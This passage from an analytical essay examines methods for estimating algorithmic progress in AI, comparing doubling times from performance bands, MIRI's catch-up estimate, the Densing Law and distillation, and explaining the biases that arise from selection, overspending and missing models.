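The choice of tasks is a form of selection. Hernandez and Brown looked for tasks that had attracted heavy investment and where researchers agreed progress had been large, so problems that many people had worked on without much success would not have qualified.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted an equation to ImageNet results instead of following the record holders at one level of performance. They estimated that better algorithms halved the required compute every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Halving every 9 months would reduce the required compute about 650-fold over seven years, far more than the other study's 44-fold. But the interval includes that study's 16 months, so the two do not contradict each other. Fitting an equation uses many more models, but it requires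 separating the effects of compute and date, and a correlation between compute and latent quality can bias that separation.

### Language models in a performance band

Two language models rarely have exactly the same score, so analysts usually count any model within a certain range of the older model's score as a match. Ho and colleagues tried this with perplexity to check their fitted equation, using three well-known language models as reference points.

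| Reference model | Losses that counted as a match | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87 to 3.06 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2 | 2.79 to 2.93 | 5.9 |
| Gopher | 1.87 to 2.32 | 6.9 |

The doubling times estimated using Megatron-LM and GPT-2 as reference models differ by a factor of 2.5, although their bands overlap. Ho and colleagues did not rely on this method, because its results depended heavily on the reference model and few later models had both a suitable score and a known amount of compute.

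Wide bands also make progress look faster, because a later model can count as a match even if it is much worse than the first. The models in a band that used the least compute are often among the weakest. In the main fit by Ho and colleagues, a difference in loss of about 0.07 corresponds to a doubling of compute, so the Gopher band spans about six doublings.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* repeated the exercise with bands 0.3 units wide on its combined capability scale. The researchers took the first model in each band with known compute and fitted a line if at least three models had set records. Under the study's main estimate of how capability depends on compute, a model at the top of a band needs about six times as much compute as one at the bottom, even if both use the same algorithms.

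| Capability band | Models in the band | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.1 | 12 | 5 times |
| 0.9 to 1.2 | 11 | 3 times |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 9 | 400 times |
| 1.3 to 1.6 | 7 | 300 times |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | 12 | 10 times |
| 1.7 to 2.0 | 10 | 40 times |
| 1.8 to 2.1 | 8 | 20 times |
| 1.9 to 2.2 | 9 | 10 times |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | 8 | 2 times |
| 2.1 to 2.4 | 6 | 2 times |

The median is 10 times a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months. The geometric mean is 15 and the ordinary mean is 79, so the summary depends heavily on how an analyst treats the two extreme bands. Neighbouring bands share many of the same models, so the table contains far fewer than ten independent measurements. Even so, moving the band from 1.3–1.6 to 1.4–1.7 reduces the estimate from 300 to 10. The researchers called the method "quite unreliable" and put it in an appendix.

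### When the first model overspent

The first company to reach a given performance level may have better algorithms than its rivals, or it may just spend more on compute. If it spent more, another developer with good algorithms may match the result within weeks using much less compute. The analyst then records a steep fall in required compute, although the better algorithms may have existed all along.

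Grok 4 and GPT-5 were released about a month apart, with a fivefold difference in compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that extrapolating this difference over a year would give an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

The size of the error depends on the number of years, T, that the comparison covers. If the first model used *w* times as much compute as it needed, the estimated yearly gain is too high by a factor of *w*^(1/T). If the last model used *v* times as much as it needed, the estimate is too low by a factor of *v*^(1/T). The table assumes a true doubling time of 12 months. It shows the effect of a first model that used five times as much compute as it needed, and of a last model that used 2.1 times as much as it needed, which is the saving Hernandez and Brown found when they shrank ResNet-50.

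| Time between the models | Doubling time if the first model overspent 5-fold (months) | Doubling time if the last one overspent 2.1-fold (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.1 | no progress |
| 1 year | 3.6 | no progress |
| 2 years | 5.6 | 26 |
| 7 years | 9.0 | 14 |

A first model that used more compute than it needed affects the AlexNet comparison much less than it affects comparisons between recent language models, which often cover a year or less.

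Growth in the number of models has a similar effect. When the first model reaches a performance level, the analyst has only that model's compute to use, but a year later there may be ten models to choose from. Suppose that latent quality has a standard deviation of 2.1 doublings, roughly the figure from Mertens and colleagues' data. Among ten models with the same performance, the one that needed the least compute would have used about a ninth as much as the typical one, even if all ten came out on the same day. If the first model was typical, the analyst would count that ninefold difference as progress.

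The bias is probably smaller in practice, since good algorithms also help a developer to be first.

### When nobody aims for an old level

Developers usually want the best model that their budget allows. Few try to match a two-year-old model with as little compute as possible. The lowest compute on record for a recent model that matches it may therefore be much higher than necessary, which makes progress look slower than it is.

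An analyst can reduce this problem by fixing the amount of compute and tracking the best performance instead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also did this, comparing models whose compute was within a factor of about 1.4 of a chosen amount. Capability rose by a median of 0.4 units a year. With the study's main compute slope, that is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 11 times a year, close to the median of 10 from the capability bands. But the rates at different amounts of compute ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, equivalent to gains of about 2 times to more than 10,000 times a year, so the agreement between the medians is weak support for either.

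Hobbyists and researchers sometimes try to match an older model's performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The cost fell 600-fold, halving every 9 months.

The post suggests that this saving breaks down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from using the hardware better, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed for training. Together they give a factor of 40, or a doubling time of about 16 months, but the breakdown is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

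### MIRI's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year

MIRI uses "catch-up progress" to mean the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, as distinct from the improvement that better algorithms bring to the most capable models. Its analysis covers 2023 to 2025 and combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each of several scores, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached or exceeded that score with less compute than any earlier model that did so.

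These lines produced the median of 16 times a year and the weighted mean of about 60 given earlier. The author chose the weights, and also considered other research before settling on an overall expectation of 20 times a year, with a range of 2 to 200.

The rates for individual scores range from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. The highest is for a score of 45, where all the records fall between February and September 2025. That trend begins with Grok 3, a very large model from xAI. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less estimated compute. Removing this score lowers the weighted mean from 57 (before rounding) to about 25 but hardly changes the median.

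Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B are likely cases of the first-model problem, because their developers may have used extra compute to make up for less efficient algorithms. When the author excluded both models, the weighted mean fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so they do not explain the fast rate. Even without Grok 3, the rate for a score of 45 is above 3,000 times a year. The records at that level cover only a few months, so any large difference between models produces a very high yearly rate.

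The rerun does not address a more basic objection, which is that an inefficient leading model is easier to catch up with than an efficient one. A single average describes neither case well. The compute needed to match an efficient model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google should fall more slowly than the compute needed to match a model with mediocre algorithms.

The method also tends to select models whose compute is understated. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of about 200 times a year because Epoch AI's database contained incorrect compute figures for two small models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. The author corrected the figures after checking the models that had the most influence on the trends. Overstated compute would probably have gone unnoticed, since a model with that error is rarely the one recorded as using the least compute.

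Restricting the data to the most reliable compute estimates gives a median of 13 and a weighted mean of 47. Including the least reliable ones, such as the estimate for Grok 4, raises the median to 70 and produces a rate of more than 10^16 times a year for a score of 50. The author had given scores of 50 and above no weight, so this absurd result affects the median but not the weighted mean.

In the main analysis, the rate was below 10 times a year for only three scores, and two of these had records covering less than two months. The results therefore give some reason to think that recent catch-up was faster than the factor of 3 a year that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training up to 2023, but much less support for any particular number. The median is a better summary than the weighted mean, which depends strongly on one score.

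Some of the speed comes from reasoning models, because the analysis uses their scores at the highest reasoning effort but counts only training compute. Developers may also tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks in the index, many of which did not exist when they trained the older models.

A comparison of two models from Alibaba suggests that reasoning is not the whole explanation. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about one-eleventh of the training compute. Its answers also contained about seven times as many tokens, but the two base models, which had not yet learned to reason at length, performed about equally well on a separate set of tests. An 11-fold saving over that period is equivalent to about 47-fold a year, though the author deliberately chose two models that were unusually efficient for their time.

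### Missing models at either end of the trend

A complete dataset would include, from the beginning, the model that reached each score with the least compute. The data behind MIRI's estimate include few weak models from before 2023, so GPT-4, with an index score of 21.5, is the first model in the dataset to reach scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20. Weaker models trained with less compute had probably already reached at least the lowest of these scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scores 8.3, but the dataset has no compute estimate for it.

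This gap makes the early compute estimates too high. Between March 2023 and August 2025, the compute needed for a score of 5 appears to fall by a factor of about 16 a year. If a model with a tenth of GPT-4's compute had reached that score by March 2023, the factor would be only about 6. The author gave the lowest scores less weight for this reason. Some of the early scores are also estimates by Artificial Analysis rather than test results, but starting the analysis in July 2024 gives a similar median of about 17.

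Missing models at the end of the trend have the opposite effect, making progress look too slow. If a university group matches GPT-4 with very little compute but nobody runs the ten benchmarks on its model, the lowest recorded compute stays too high. The same happens when a company keeps its compute figures secret, and many of the most efficient recent models may be missing for this reason.

Secrecy can also affect the start of a trend. OpenAI's o1 came out before Grok 3, may have reached the same level, and plausibly used less compute. If so, a reliable estimate of o1's training compute would make the trend for that level start earlier and at a lower amount of compute. Whether secrecy makes progress look too fast or too slow therefore depends on when the missing models came out, and better coverage of recent models alone would not remove the bias.

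### Fewer parameters at the same performance

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures size in parameters instead of training compute. It defines a model's capability density as

density = parameters that a reference model would need for the same performance / actual parameters.

A model with a density of 2 performs as well as a reference model twice its size. Among open base models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months on five widely used benchmarks. At that rate, the smallest model that reaches a given level of performance shrinks about 12-fold each year.

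A model with half the parameters and twice the data takes about the same compute to train, so the result does not mean that training compute falls 12-fold. Developers have good reason to make this trade because a smaller model takes less compute to run.

A weakness of the trend is that it follows only the densest models. Developers who release more small models, or tune more of them to the five benchmarks, will tend to raise the maximum. According to the study, the growth rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference model.

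*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) shows how much the choice of test can matter. It examined how accurately 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, recalled facts. The fitted equation was

accuracy = constant + 0.149 × log10(parameters) + monthly gain × months.

If density had doubled every 3.5 months on this test, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. The estimated gain was 0.13 points a month, which is not statistically different from zero. If that estimate were exact, density would take almost three years to double.

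This regression also describes the average model in its sample, while the Densing Law describes the best, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap in the rate. More likely, smaller models have become much better at reasoning and at the skills that common benchmarks test, while storing facts still takes about as many parameters as before. A smaller model that matches an older one on an index of reasoning and coding tests may therefore store far fewer facts.

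### What small models owe to large ones

A model that takes little compute to run can match an older one partly because a larger model helped to train it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that this process, called distillation, is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality has fallen about threefold a year. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too, and they overtake much bigger older models.

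A reader of the post objected that distillation should raise efficiency only once, because after every small model has a larger teacher, the small models improve at the same rate as the large ones. The post's author replied with an example in which one developer distils an older teacher into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distils a better teacher into one with 40 billion. The two models might perform equally well, because the better teacher makes up for the smaller size. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance can therefore keep falling as long as the teachers improve, even if the distillation method stays the same.

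The example concerns the cost of running a model, but the argument also applies to training compute. Analysts usually leave out the teacher's compute, so if teachers improve mainly because companies spend more on them, part of the apparent fall in training compute comes from someone else's larger training run.

Whether an estimate should include distilled models depends on its purpose. MIRI's estimate includes them on the grounds that developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. That is reasonable for predicting how soon other developers can match today's leading models, as long as those developers have access to a good teacher model or its outputs. The measured rate is too high for a developer without such access, or for a forecast of how fast algorithms would improve if nobody trained larger models.
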